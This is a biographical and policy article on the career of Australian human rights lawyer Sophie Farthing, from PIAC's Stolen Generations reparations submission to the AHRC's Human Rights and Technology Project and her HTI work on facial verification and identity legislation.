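# Sophie Farthing: from human rights lawyer to head of the Policy Lab at the UTS Human Technology Institute

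## Who is Sophie Farthing, and what did she do before she worked on technology?

Sophie Farthing is an Australian human rights lawyer who heads the Policy Lab at the Human Technology Institute (HTI), according to *Sophie Farthing*, a speaker biography from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. HTI is part of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) and works on the human-centred use, governance and regulation of technology. Its Policy Lab deals with law and public policy. Between 2006 and early 2017, Farthing worked mostly for courts, a law reform body and two organisations that campaign and litigate over people's rights. By the end of that period she was writing detailed proposals for lawmakers on subjects that had little to do with technology.

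Farthing worked at the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) before she joined the Australian Human Rights Commission (AHRC), where she led the Human Rights and Technology Project. PIAC, now called the Justice and Equity Centre, is an independent non-profit law and policy organisation in Sydney that dates from 1982. It runs test cases, many of them for people who could not afford to sue, and draws on them when it argues for changes in the law. The AHRC is an independent statutory body that advises on human rights and promotes them.

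None of these bodies can make law, so they write submissions, which are responses to government consultations or parliamentary inquiries. In an inquiry, a committee of members of parliament invites submissions on set questions, calls some of the writers to give evidence in person, and publishes a report with recommendations. The government replies and may adopt all, some or none of the recommendations.

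### Training and first posts

Farthing's University of Technology Sydney staff profile, *Sophie Farthing*, gives the fullest chronology of her career. She took a combined degree in law and social work, with first-class honours, at the University of New South Wales. In January 2006 she became a research associate at the Federal Circuit Court of Australia, and that July she was admitted as a solicitor in New South Wales. She left the court in April 2007 and moved to London that September for a master's in human rights law at the London School of Economics. From September 2008 to May 2009 she was a research assistant at the Law Commission of England and Wales, the statutory body that reviews the law there and recommends reforms.

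She then worked as judicial assistant to Baroness Hale of Richmond at the United Kingdom Supreme Court from August 2009 to May 2010. Hale was then the court's only female justice and later became its president. Judicial assistants are lawyers early in their careers who research points of law for a justice and summarise applications for permission to appeal. Another biography, the International Institute of Communications' *Sophie Farthing*, gives her title as "Research Assistant", which is probably a looser name for the same job. The justices decide the cases and sign the judgments, so the post is evidence of her training, but outsiders can't infer her views from it.

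In May 2010 she became a policy officer at Liberty, a British membership organisation founded in 1934, and she stayed for three years. Liberty combined campaigning, test cases, lobbying and free legal advice, according to its *A Year in Review 2012* (2012). Its policy staff answered government consultations, sent evidence to parliamentary committees and did funded research, as described in Liberty (2011). That document was a response to the commission that the British government had set up to consider a UK bill of rights, and it names Farthing as one of three staff members whom readers could contact. It is unclear whether she wrote any of it. The papers from her years in Liberty's *Policy briefings archive* (2019), several of them on extradition and the bill of rights, have titles and dates but no authors, so her own part in Liberty's work is undocumented.

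Back in Australia, she taught at Australian Catholic University for the first half of 2014. In August she joined PIAC as Senior Policy Officer and stayed until March 2017. Edward Santow was PIAC's chief executive for most of that time.

### The submission on the Stolen Generations

One long document from Farthing's years at PIAC has only her name on the cover, and it is the best available guide to how she worked before she turned to technology.

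Its subject is the Stolen Generations, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children whom Australian governments took from their families under policies of assimilation. In 1997 a national inquiry published *Bringing Them Home*, which recommended that governments make reparations, including an apology, guarantees against repetition, monetary compensation, and measures to restore what people had lost and help them recover. New South Wales apologised but maintained that the federal government should pay the compensation. Nearly two decades later, a committee of the state's upper house opened an inquiry into whether the state's response had been adequate.

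Farthing (2015), in *Submission to General Purpose Standing Committee No. 3*, urged the state to stop waiting for a national scheme and set up its own reparations tribunal. She found no constitutional reason why only the federal government should pay. Tasmania had already set aside $5 million under a 2006 Act.

She reviewed earlier lawsuits to answer the objection that people with good claims can sue. Joy Williams, whom the Aborigines Welfare Board controlled from birth until she was 18, lost in the New South Wales Supreme Court in 1999 and had to pay the state's costs. Lorna Cubillo and Peter Gunner lost in the Federal Court the following year. Donald and Sylvia Collard, whose seven children went into state care from 1958, lost in Western Australia in 2013. The trial judge spared them the state's legal costs because the case was of public interest, but the appeal court overturned that decision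 in 2015.

The one clear exception was a man named Trevorrow, who won $525,000 in 2007. South Australian officials had taken him when he was 13 months old, after he went into hospital with a stomach illness. He proved that the officials knew they were acting unlawfully, and the court gave him extra time to bring the claim. Farthing described his case in full and still concluded that litigation was rarely workable because it was slow and expensive, time limits often ruled it out, and the loser risked having to pay the other side's costs. Four cases are a small sample that leaves out any claims settled quietly, but the costs orders alone would deter most people without money.

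The tribunal she proposed would have six members, at least half of them Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people. Anyone removed as a child under laws aimed specifically at Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people could claim. So could any Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person taken by a government or its agents before the end of 1975, even under general child welfare law. The draft also allowed claims from descendants of people who had died, relatives harmed by the removal, and whole communities.

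Farthing drew on an earlier scheme in her approach to proof. For decades the state had held Aboriginal workers' wages in trust without paying them out, and after 2004 it ran a programme to return the money. PIAC represented eight claimants and passed 40 more claims to law firms acting without charge. PIAC found that the state would not accept spoken testimony alone, even where it admitted that no documents existed because it had kept poor records. The new tribunal would therefore accept looser evidence than a court does, and it would search government files itself before putting the burden on the claimant. People would have ten years to apply, with extensions possible, because many had never heard of the wages programme before it closed. The tribunal would have to decide each claim within 12 months.

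The tribunal could award eligible claimants counselling, language and culture training, a memorial, or money for a current need such as travel to see family. To receive compensation, a claimant would also have to prove a particular harm, such as assault or labour exploitation, or an injury caused by the removal. Farthing endorsed a sliding scale of payments, with a maximum of $200,000 and an average of $65,000, that a royal commission on child sexual abuse in institutions had recommended about three weeks earlier. She accepted that courts would generally award more, and wanted claimants to keep the right to sue. Anyone unhappy with a decision could have the state's general administrative tribunal reconsider it on the merits. The wages programme had offered no outside appeal, although its own reviews of interim assessments had raised the average payment significantly.

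Most of this design came from PIAC's earlier work rather than from Farthing. PIAC first proposed a tribunal in 1997 and consulted more than 150 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about it in 2001. The draft bill attached to the submission dates from 2008, six years before she arrived. It sends appeals to a New South Wales tribunal that did not exist in 2008, so somebody at PIAC had revised it since then. The revision was incomplete, because the bill still opens with the words the federal Parliament uses to enact a law. The 2015 text added the recent court decisions and the royal commission's figures, and explained how each clause of the bill related to what had gone wrong with the wages programme.

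### Bail, policing and a database

*Bringing Them Home* had asked for guarantees against repetition. On that basis, Farthing devoted about a third of the submission to child protection and criminal justice in 2015. Close to one in ten Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children were then in foster, kinship or residential care, 11 times the rate for other children. She granted that these children were perhaps not "stolen" in the older sense, but argued that they too were losing their connection to family and community.

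Farthing argued that courts and police set bail conditions which young Aboriginal people often could not meet, such as having stable accommodation, and that police then enforced them strictly. New South Wales police increased their bail checks by roughly 400 per cent between January 2007 and September 2010, and some of PIAC's clients had been in trouble for arriving home five minutes after curfew. A main purpose of bail is to get the accused to court, yet in 2006–07 fewer than 2 per cent of children and young people had failed to appear or had a warrant issued for their arrest. Farthing wanted the law to list the disadvantages that a judge must weigh before refusing bail to a young Aboriginal person, following the practice of a Toronto court for Aboriginal defendants. She also criticised "proactive policing", in which officers seek out and check on people they think likely to offend, because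 in PIAC's experience it drew Aboriginal people into the justice system unnecessarily.

The evidence for this part of the submission is weaker than for the part on the tribunal. Much of it depends on what clients told PIAC's lawyers, and people tend to see a lawyer when something has gone wrong. The studies she cited on police searches and move-on powers were from 2006 and 1999. She had better support on bail, since the Australian Institute of Criminology had found overzealous enforcement in its own national research.

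One of her examples concerns an out-of-date computer record. A girl whom the submission calls Jenny had been on bail on condition that she stay with her mother at all times. The condition ended when her case did. About two weeks later, police found her in the city with friends and arrested her because their system still showed the condition as current. Her mother offered to fax the order proving that it had ended. An officer replied that if the arrest was wrong, the court was to blame for not updating the system. Jenny spent the night in a juvenile detention centre, and in the morning the prosecutor told the magistrate about the error in the record.

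In 2011 PIAC and the law firm Maurice Blackburn began a class action for other young people whom police had detained because of old or inaccurate entries in the same database, known as COPS. The Supreme Court approved a settlement of more than $1.85 million, according to the Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *PIAC Bulletin* (2016). Police had arrested, handcuffed and strip-searched one 14-year-old client three times within two weeks. The action started three years before Farthing joined PIAC, and there is no sign in the bulletin or her submission that she worked on it. She cited it as evidence and blamed the harm on the officers' inflexibility as well as the bad data, because a caution or a notice to attend court would have left time to find the mistake.

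### What New South Wales did

Santow gave oral evidence for the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) in March 2016. In the transcript, NSW Parliament's *Report of Proceedings Before General Purpose Standing Committee No. 3* (2016), one committee member thanks him for an "incredibly detailed submission" and calls the draft bill excellent, and another takes up the bail proposals. The committee reported in June and unanimously recommended a reparations scheme. By PIAC's own count, the report cited its submission 86 times, so the committee evidently used it a great deal, though not necessarily with approval each time.

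The government responded that December with a package worth more than $73 million, including payments of about $75,000 each to some 730 survivors, according to SBS's *Compensation for NSW stolen generations*. The package did not include a tribunal like the one PIAC had drafted. According to NSW Government's *About the Reparations Scheme*, the scheme took applications from July 2017 to June 2023, and late ones until March 2024. It covered survivors who had come into the care of the state's Aborigines Protection or Welfare Boards before June 1969, and offered them personal apologies and help finding their records. The payments were ex gratia, meaning the state accepted no legal duty to make them, and survivors could also get $7,000 towards funeral costs, according to Find & Connect's *Stolen Generations Reparations Scheme, New South Wales government*.

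The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) called the announcement a step in the right direction but objected to the $75,000 limit, the lack of payments for descendants and the exclusion of unpaid wages. Lawyers at Carroll & O'Dea, a firm that had been running a class action for survivors, went further in *The NSW Stolen Generations Reparations Scheme*. They found the scheme impossible to reconcile with the committee's recommendation, which had not limited reparations to people who had been in the boards' charge. On that point the state fell short of what Farthing had asked for. It came closer for survivors who did qualify. The $75,000 was more than the royal commission's average of $65,000, and the state paid it for the removal itself, whereas PIAC's bill would have required proof of some further harm or injury.

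Farthing left PIAC in March 2017, a few months before the scheme opened, and started at the AHRC in April.

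## What did she do on the Human Rights and Technology Project?

At the AHRC, Farthing was Senior Policy Adviser to Santow, her former chief executive, who had become Australia's Human Rights Commissioner in 2016. Her best-documented work there was the Human Rights and Technology Project, an inquiry into how new technology affects people's rights and which laws should change. The AHRC launched the project in 2018 and published the final report in 2021. Sources disagree about when she left.

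Lauren Perry, who was Santow's executive and research assistant at the AHRC and now works in the Policy Lab, told UTS (2025) that she, Santow and Farthing knew very little about the subject when the project started, but understood that it was important and moving fast. She remembered the three of them sitting in a room, trying to work out what the new problems were and how they affected people. This comes from a friendly staff profile, but it fits Farthing's career, which included no technology job before 2017.

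Farthing's IAPP biography credits her with leading the project, but the AHRC named Santow as its leader in 2018. He probably led it as commissioner while she ran the policy work under him. He signed the forewords and sent the final report to the Attorney-General. She helped draft the first publication and is one of six people named as authors in the last. Her name comes first there only because the list is alphabetical. The AHRC took sole responsibility for the content, so outsiders can't tell which recommendations were hers.

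She also worked on the monitoring of prisons and other places of detention. Australia ratified the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture (OPCAT) in December 2017, which committed it to regular independent inspections. The AHRC consulted on how to set these up and published its recommendations in 2020.

### The Issues Paper, 2018

Santow, Farthing, Zoe Paleologos and Lisa Webber Corr drafted the *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), which the AHRC launched at a conference in Sydney that July. They started with a broad range of topics, including drones, 3-D printed guns, predictive policing and social media news feeds, and asked the public which issues the AHRC should concentrate on. They also asked about gaps in Australian law, the experience of other countries, and how well the law protected people when AI contributed to decisions about them.

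One of the main examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US judges used in bail and sentencing decisions. It scored defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending, using more than 100 factors that did not include race. The news organisation ProPublica looked at about 5,000 defendants in one Florida county. Among those who did not reoffend, African Americans were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated medium or high risk. The company that made the tool insisted it was fair but would not disclose how it worked. A defendant argued that this secrecy denied him due process, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him because the sentencing judge had also relied on other factors.

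The second round of consultation produced an Australian counterpart, similar to what Farthing had written about at PIAC. New South Wales police used an algorithm-based programme to identify people at risk of offending. In *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*, Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021) noted that several submitters had pointed to the disproportionate number of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people on the programme. One of those submitters was Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that had worked with PIAC on the police database class action. In 2015 a state tribunal had allowed the police to keep information about the risk model secret.

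UTS, her later employer, responded to the Issues Paper with contributions from every faculty. In the foreword to its response, *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), Verity Firth, UTS's executive director for social justice, argued that listing risks and opportunities was not enough. The university supported "human rights by design", or considering people's rights during product development. It also noted that AI could expose prejudice in human decisions.

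As well as making a submission, UTS was one of four partners that gave the project expertise and some of its resources. The others were the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills and the legal publisher LexisNexis. Firth also sat on the group of outside experts who advised the AHRC. Santow, Perry and Farthing all went to work at UTS afterwards.

### The Discussion Paper, 2019

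The Australian Human Rights Commission (AHRC) had planned to publish its proposals in early 2019 and finish by early 2020, but both stages ran about a year late. When the Discussion Paper came out in December 2019, the project had two main subjects: AI in decisions about people, and access to technology for people with disability. AI had drawn the strongest response in the first round, according to the AHRC's *Discussion Paper* (2019). People repeatedly told the AHRC, "I'm starting to realise that my personal information can be used against me".

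The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* (2020) reproduced the 29 proposals and nine narrower questions that had replaced the earlier open questions. The Commission had also narrowed its definition of "AI-informed decision-making". In 2018 the term had covered any decision engaging human rights in which AI supplied an input. Under the new definition, AI had to have materially assisted the decision, and the decision had to have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, a test borrowed from EU data protection law. Refusing a benefit would count if the official relied on an AI-generated risk score, but not if the official merely typed the refusal in a word processor developed with AI.

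In *Submission*, Bennett Moses, Churches and colleagues still wanted clearer terminology and thought the AHRC should treat the exercise as part of a broader law reform project. The AHRC eventually decided not to put its definition into legislation. It accepted the argument, which Herbert Smith Freehills and others had made, that the law should generally regulate decisions rather than the technology behind them.

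PIAC's April 2020 reply, *Australian Human Rights Commission Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper*, focused on people with disability and people who were homeless. PIAC did not trust industry to regulate itself and wanted a well-funded independent body to enforce the rules. It also worried that AI-informed decisions would breach the privacy of people sleeping rough. Liberty Victoria's *Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* called for extra protections when technology targeted vulnerable groups or served criminal justice purposes.

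The AHRC also held roundtables and interviewed experts. Farthing and colleagues referred to a thirteenth roundtable and a submission numbered 48 from the second round alone. The submitters they cited were mostly lawyers, academics, companies, public bodies and advocacy groups, who are not necessarily the people subject to automated decisions. A national poll the AHRC commissioned in 2020 partly made up for this.

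### Robodebt

Submitters were particularly concerned about Robodebt, a federal programme that between 2015 and 2019 recovered supposed overpayments of social security. A computer compared people's income in tax office records with what they had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. If the two did not match, the system treated the difference as evidence of undeclared income and automatically sent a debt notice.

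The main flaw was that the programme often spread the annual income shown in tax records evenly across the year, although benefits depend on income in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six months, reporting everything correctly. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden $13,000, and she has to show that she hasn't.

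In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund $721 million to 373,000 people. That November it agreed to pay a further $112 million to settle a class action, and to stop pursuing $398 million in wrongly raised debts. The errors fell disproportionately on already disadvantaged people, since everyone in the scheme had been receiving social security.

Calling Robodebt AI is a stretch. Its calculation was fixed and simple, and it qualified only because the AHRC counted some forms of automation as AI. That choice seems sensible, because a false debt does the same harm whether simple arithmetic or a neural network produces it. But Robodebt's simplicity makes it poor evidence about systems that are too complicated to explain. The department could have explained the formula in a sentence or two, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman still had to urge it to write clearer letters.

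### The Final Report, 2021

The AHRC released the Final Report, with 38 recommendations, in May 2021 (*Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights*, 2021). Farthing wrote it with John Howell, Katerina Lecchi, Zoe Paleologos, Phoebe Saintilan and Santow. Their strictest recommendations were for the federal government.

Before an agency used AI to make administrative decisions, the law would require it to carry out a human rights impact assessment and consult the people most likely to be affected. The assessment would cover whether the system complied with international human rights law, whether it automated any decision that required discretion, whether people could review its decisions, and whether legislation authorised it. In 2019 the AHRC had proposed a cost-benefit analysis, but most submitters preferred an assessment focused on human rights. A few objected to the time and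 cost of public consultation. A bigger weakness is that the agency would apparently assess its own system, and an agency that badly wanted to save money might be biased towards approving it.

Once the system was running, the agency would have to notify people when AI had materially contributed to a decision about them. In the AHRC's poll, 85 per cent of respondents thought such notice important. The Digital Industry Group, which represents technology companies, warned of "notice fatigue" if the notices contained nothing useful. The AHRC's final version added that each notice must explain how to challenge the decision. It also recommended a public audit of all current and planned government uses of AI, although Microsoft thought it better to focus on building officials' skills.

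In 2019 the AHRC proposed that nobody should deploy a system where its decisions could infringe human rights unless it could reasonably explain them. Amazon Web Services, Telstra and the Australian Academy of Science opposed this, and some submitters feared it would inhibit innovation. In 2021 the AHRC kept a firm rule only for government, which should not make an administrative decision unless it could generate reasons or a technical explanation for it.

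It also wanted to amend the law so that an existing right to reasons clearly covered automated decisions. A 2018 tax case, *Pintarich*, had raised some doubt about this. An official had used a computer program to generate a letter to a taxpayer about his debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a reviewable "decision", because a decision required a mental process of reaching a conclusion. The third judge disagreed, saying that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies made them.

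### A benefits decision, step by step

If these recommendations had become law, Centrelink would have to consult benefit recipients about an AI tool and check that legislation authorised its use before adopting it. If Centrelink then cut a woman's payment because the tool estimated that she earned more than she declared, its letter to her would have to disclose the role of AI and explain how to challenge the result.

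She could then ask for reasons. Centrelink would have to set out its findings on the important facts and the evidence for them, such as a tax record showing that she earned $1,000 in a particular fortnight. If her payslips show that she earned nothing in that fortnight, she could use them to dispute the finding. She could also request a technical explanation in a form that an independent expert could check. The AHRC suggested that this might include the data used to train the system, the factors behind the outcome and the results of any testing, but it did not prescribe the contents.

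If she still disagreed, she could ask a person at Centrelink to reconsider, and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which the Administrative Review Tribunal has since replaced. The tribunal could reexamine the facts and make a new decision. A court could also review whether the process was lawful, but it would normally send the case back rather than decide what she was owed.

Some submitters, including the Commonwealth Bank, doubted the value of human review because people can introduce errors as well as correct them. Social security claimants could already appeal to the tribunal during Robodebt, so what these rights would mainly add for the woman is the notice, the technical explanation and the checks before launch. She would still have to pursue the case herself, shortly after losing income. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, was among those who warned the AHRC about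 leaving that burden on individuals.

### Companies, facial recognition and a new commissioner

The AHRC proposed lighter rules for companies. It wanted a law requiring them to notify people about AI-informed decisions, but it only encouraged them to carry out human rights impact assessments. The law would presume that a company was liable for its decisions, however it made them, unless the company proved otherwise. If a company's technology prevented it from producing information that a court or regulator had ordered, the court or regulator could draw an adverse inference. A bank that could not show why its model had refused a loan would therefore risk losing a case about the refusal.

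In the report's executive summary, Farthing and colleagues wrote that the AHRC recommended a legal ban on "black box" AI in companies' decisions and a body to which people could appeal, but neither is among its 38 recommendations. The ban looks like a remnant of the 2019 proposal. In *Human rights meet artificial intelligence*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the recommendations "reasonably moderate" compared with some of the rules under discussion overseas for digital platforms.

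The AHRC's position on facial recognition became more demanding over the course of the project. In 2019 it proposed a federal moratorium on using the technology in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, until there were proper safeguards. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) extended the proposed moratorium to state and territory governments, to other biometric technology, and to any use with a high risk to human rights, such as policing. The AHRC was concerned about surveillance and about high error rates for some racial groups. It did not seek a general ban, and unlocking a phone with one's face would presumably have remained legal.

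The AHRC also wanted an AI Safety Commissioner, an idea it had explored in a 2019 white paper with the World Economic Forum. This would be an independent statutory office, either new or inside an existing body. The commissioner would train regulators, investigate trends, advise policymakers and issue guidance to government and business. The recommendations did not include a power to fine anyone or stop a system from operating, so enforcement would have stayed with existing regulators and the courts.

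### Access for people with disability

Fifteen of the 38 recommendations concerned accessible technology. The AHRC asked the Attorney-General to create a standard for digital communication technology under the Disability Discrimination Act. Governments would have to meet recognised accessibility standards and favour suppliers that did the same. The AHRC recommended only an inquiry into industry's compliance with those standards, although PIAC had asked for enforcement.

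Under some of these recommendations, free-to-air broadcasters would provide at least 14 hours a week of audio description, a spoken account of what is on screen, and later at least 21. They would caption everything on their primary and secondary channels within five years, and streaming services would also have minimum requirements. Government agencies would provide sign language interpreters at emergency announcements. In 2019 the AHRC had asked only for economic modelling of cheaper wholesale broadband for people with disability in financial difficulty. By 2021 it wanted NBN Co, which runs the national network, to introduce a concessional rate.

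### What governments took up

The federal government had not responded to the report by March 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias*. Santow complained that year that finished reform proposals were going unused.

The clearest success since then is the right to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, which Parliament created in 2024 and took effect in June 2025. The AHRC deserves only part of the credit, because the Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended a similar right in 2014. The same Act requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, the kinds of significant decisions they make using computer programs. This is much weaker than the notice the AHRC wanted, because people will have to find and read a general policy instead of hearing about their own case.

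In November 2025 the federal government announced an AI Safety Institute, which overlaps with the proposed commissioner's advisory work but is not an independent statutory office. No Australian government appears to have adopted the moratorium on facial recognition.

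## How did she come to lead the Policy Lab, and what does the job involve?

Farthing was working at HTI by October 2022. Her University of Technology Sydney profile lists her AHRC post as ending on 1 September that year, and Santow (2022) named her as one of HTI's staff in his speech at its official launch on 18 October. The biographies that stop at 2021 describe her work on the Human Rights and Technology Project, which finished that year, so they don't necessarily contradict the profile. September is probably approximate, because every date in the profile falls on the first of a month.

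It is less clear when she took charge of the Policy Lab. She introduced herself as its head in a webinar on 2 June 2023. HTI does not appear to have announced her appointment, though it announced several new fellows that year. Her staff profile still lists her as Responsible Technology Program Lead, as did University of Technology Sydney's *International Headwinds, New Technology and Social Justice* (2025), a notice for a panel discussion that reused much of the profile's wording. Most likely she started under that title and nobody updated the profile, but she may have held both titles at once.

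### Working with Santow and Perry

HTI is the third institution where Farthing has worked with Santow, after PIAC and the AHRC, and the second where she has worked with Perry. Santow moved to UTS in 2021 as an industry professor, and Perry followed a few months later as his project manager, according to UTS. Both were founding members of HTI in 2022. If Farthing's profile is right, she stayed at the AHRC for about a year after Santow left. There is no public account of how HTI recruited her.

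The three have often written together since then. When an HTI paper agrees with the AHRC's 2021 report, that is weak evidence that the report was right, because some of the same people wrote both.

Santow began his launch speech with a case from PIAC. About ten years earlier, a child had asked PIAC for help because police kept approaching him at school, in the street, and at home between midnight and 6 am. More children came, some as young as 12, and PIAC learned that police had put them on the Suspect Target Management Plan. This was apparently the same algorithm-based programme that submitters later raised with the AHRC. All these clients had dark skin, and Parliament later heard that more than half of the children on the plan were Aboriginal. PIAC took on the first client before Farthing joined, but she criticised the same style of policing in her 2015 submission.

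### What the lab produces

HTI has a Skills Lab, a Tools Lab and a Policy Lab, according to UN Global Compact Network Australia's *Ed Santow*. Santow leads the institute with Nicholas Davis and Sally Cripps. His title is Director, Policy and Governance, so Farthing presumably reports to him.

Much of the policy work consists of writing submissions. In the second half of 2023 and early 2024, HTI made submissions about AI to the federal government and a United Nations advisory body, and about digital identity to parliamentary committees. In February 2026, its staff responded to a New South Wales inquiry into software that allocates work and monitors employees. They supported the proposed reforms but wanted amendments and a broader review of surveillance law.

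The policy staff also advise government agencies and propose new laws. Perry studies how governments in Australia and overseas regulate technology. Sarah Sacher, who joined in November 2023, previously worked at the AHRC on a model for an Australian human rights act, according to the Human Technology Institute. Davis, Perry and Santow, not Farthing, wrote HTI's model law for facial recognition, which came out in September 2022, the month Farthing's AHRC post ended.

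### The 2023 webinar

The webinar is one of the few places where the public can read Farthing's unscripted remarks. It was about *The State of AI Governance in Australia*, a report by her colleagues Lauren Solomon and Davis on how companies manage AI. Farthing chaired the session, and Davis answered most of the questions.

In the Human Technology Institute's (2023) transcript, she mentions evidence that biased algorithms entrench inequality, and "alarming things" about social media algorithms and democracy. She then calls Robodebt's impact "pretty horrific" but "less about machine learning and more about oversight". Her description is fair, and more careful than the AHRC's decision to treat the scheme as AI.

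AI experts had signed an open letter that week about the risk of human extinction, and the federal government had opened a consultation on regulating AI. Farthing called the letter "pretty alarming" but did not say whether she agreed. She said that as head of the Policy Lab she was thinking a lot about regulation, then asked Davis what it might look like. Her introductions and questions show what she considered important, but she did not set out her own programme.

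Solomon and Davis had surveyed or spoken to about 268 people. Roughly two-thirds of organisations were using AI or planned to within a year, but only about 10 per cent of the people had AI in their strategy. About a third of those already using AI had a system for governing it, which for some was a spreadsheet of risks. Other companies relied on what Davis called "guru-led governance", in which everyone defers to one colleague who supposedly understands AI.

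Davis credited Solomon with distinguishing a harm, which happens to a person and may be irreversible, from a risk, which a company may treat as a possible future cost. They sorted the sources of harm into AI systems that fail, systems that people use to mislead or attack others, and systems that work as intended but should not have been used for that purpose. One of Davis's examples of the last kind was a shop that records the number plate of every car entering its car park and matches it to a loyalty card.

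He also warned that public calls for AI regulation can leave executives thinking there is none. Australia had no AI-specific law, but company directors already had a duty of care, and laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and workplace safety applied to AI.

### Checking a face in New South Wales

Farthing spent part of that year on a New South Wales government digital identity system, for which oversight was the main issue. The state had announced in April 2022 that it would give residents a digital identity so they could prove who they were without paper documents. Service NSW, which handles many of the state's dealings with the public, was in charge of the system. HTI met with the agency several times between December 2022 and July 2023, and in October it delivered written advice that was confidential, or at least separate from the public summary. *Improving governance and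 training for the use of facial verification technology* (Santow, Farthing and Perry, 2023) is that summary.

Suppose a man wants to renew his Working with Children Check, the clearance for people whose jobs involve children. He unlocks his phone and logs in to the Service NSW app with a PIN or his face. If he uses his face, the phone compares it with an image he stored there himself, so this step does not establish his legal identity. He then takes a selfie in the app. "Liveness detection" software checks that a real, three-dimensional person is in front of the camera and not, for example, a lifelike mask of someone else. The system then compares the selfie with a photo of him the government already holds, such as the one on his driver's licence. If they match, he can send confirmation of his identity to whoever needs it, and the system destroys the selfie and the verification data.

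The comparison with the licence photo is facial verification, or one-to-one matching. The system does not search for his face among millions of others, which makes it less intrusive than the police surveillance that worried the AHRC. But it can accept an impostor, who may commit fraud in his name, or reject him, which may prevent him from getting a service he is entitled to. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 wrongful rejections per million honest users, and error rates can differ between demographic groups. Santow and colleagues also warned about hackers, about gathering so much sensitive information in one place, and about official decisions that nobody could explain.

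They were most cautious about liveness detection. It is a form of facial analysis, which often carries high risks and can be inaccurate, and the accuracy figures for the New South Wales version were not public. They still considered it justifiable if people consented, the setting was controlled, the only purpose was to prevent fraud and protect personal information, and there were effective safeguards. Outsiders can't easily assess that judgement without the figures.

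### Law, governance and training

Santow and colleagues proposed ten principles. The first was that the state should establish the system in legislation. The law and policy behind it should protect privacy, give people a real choice about taking part, and provide for independent oversight. The state had said the digital identity would not replace existing ways of proving identity. This matters because people can't meaningfully refuse if they have no alternative.

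Service NSW would have to monitor the system internally and report regularly to the public on how it performed against independent benchmarks. Everyone, including people with disability, should be able to use it, and anyone it failed should be able to get the error corrected promptly and obtain redress. The remaining principles were to explain the system to the public before rollout and make it compatible with federal and other Australian systems.

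The published principles are short and do not set a minimum accuracy rate, name the body that should oversee the system, or specify a penalty for breaking the rules. The three also did not repeat the AHRC's call for a moratorium on facial recognition. They may have thought a voluntary one-to-one check fell outside the proposed moratorium, or that helping to design the safeguards was more useful than asking the state to wait.

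The training plan had a level for each of three groups of staff:

| Staff | Format | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 executives | One workshop of 1–2 hours | Strategic and legal risks, preparing the workforce |
| 12–24 managers and operational staff | One masterclass of 3 hours | Procurement, privacy and security threats, accessible design, spotting faults across the system |
| Frontline staff, in larger groups | One course of 1–2 hours | Explaining the technology, helping customers with disability, passing on complaints |

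Including executives was a lesson from Robodebt. The royal commission had made several recommendations about training, from which Santow and colleagues concluded that everyone connected to a service needs it, not only staff who deal with the public. Frontline workers would learn to tell a single customer's problem from a fault that might affect many people. The sessions seem brief for the number of topics, and each is a one-off, even though Santow and colleagues noted that criminals keep finding new ways to cheat these systems. They did say that the training should change as the state added new products.

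They praised Service NSW as "considered and consultative" and thought the state was on its way to a world-leading system. Their praise deserves a slight discount because they had worked closely with the agency for months, on a grant from the James Martin Institute for Public Policy, a joint venture between government and universities. Santow also sat on the state's AI Review Committee, as the paper disclosed. The Australian Public Policy Institute lists him as lead researcher and Farthing, Perry and Nella Soeterboek as the rest of the team.

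### The Identity Verification Services Bill

While the state was planning its system, the federal government was trying to legislate for one already in use. Its identity verification services let banks, agencies and other organisations check a customer's documents or face against government records. Organisations used them more than 140 million times in 2022 without clear legislative authority, according to the Human Technology Institute's *Government bill needs better privacy protections* (2023). The Identity Verification Services Bill would provide that authority, and a Senate committee held an inquiry into it.

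HTI made a written submission, and Santow gave evidence at the only public hearing, in Brisbane on 30 October 2023. He accepted that some legislation was better than none, but objected that the bill mostly required organisations to obey existing privacy law, which he considered inadequate. He suggested that the government could reform the Privacy Act first, copy the stronger protections from its draft Digital ID Bill, or let the minister make additional privacy rules later.

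The Attorney-General's Department replied that waiting would make "the perfect the enemy of the good". It also argued that the two bills had different purposes, since the Digital ID Bill covered a system for the whole economy and this one mainly covered single checks. The Australian Banking Association wanted the bill passed urgently because criminals were using stolen and counterfeit documents to open accounts. HTI countered that legislating in the wrong order would force the roughly 2,700 organisations already using the services to adjust to one set of privacy rules and then another.

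HTI also objected to implied consent, which would let an organisation infer that a customer had agreed to the check, and wanted customers to agree expressly. The banks had no objection, but other witnesses doubted that express consent would achieve much if customers who refused had to go without the service. The department pointed out that organisations were free to offer another kind of check, though they were not required to.

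In the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, the committee recommended express consent, a power to make stronger privacy rules, and an interim review after 12 months, all of which HTI had requested. It also said the minister should consult the Information Commissioner, the federal privacy regulator, before making rules that affected privacy. It did not recommend waiting for Privacy Act reform or copying the protections in the other bill. Parliament passed the bill with 38 amendments, mostly on privacy matters the committee had raised, according to Biometric Update's *Australian parliament approves ID verification face biometrics bill with major amendments*. HTI can claim some credit, but the Law Council, the Information Commissioner's office and several civil liberties groups had pressed for similar changes.

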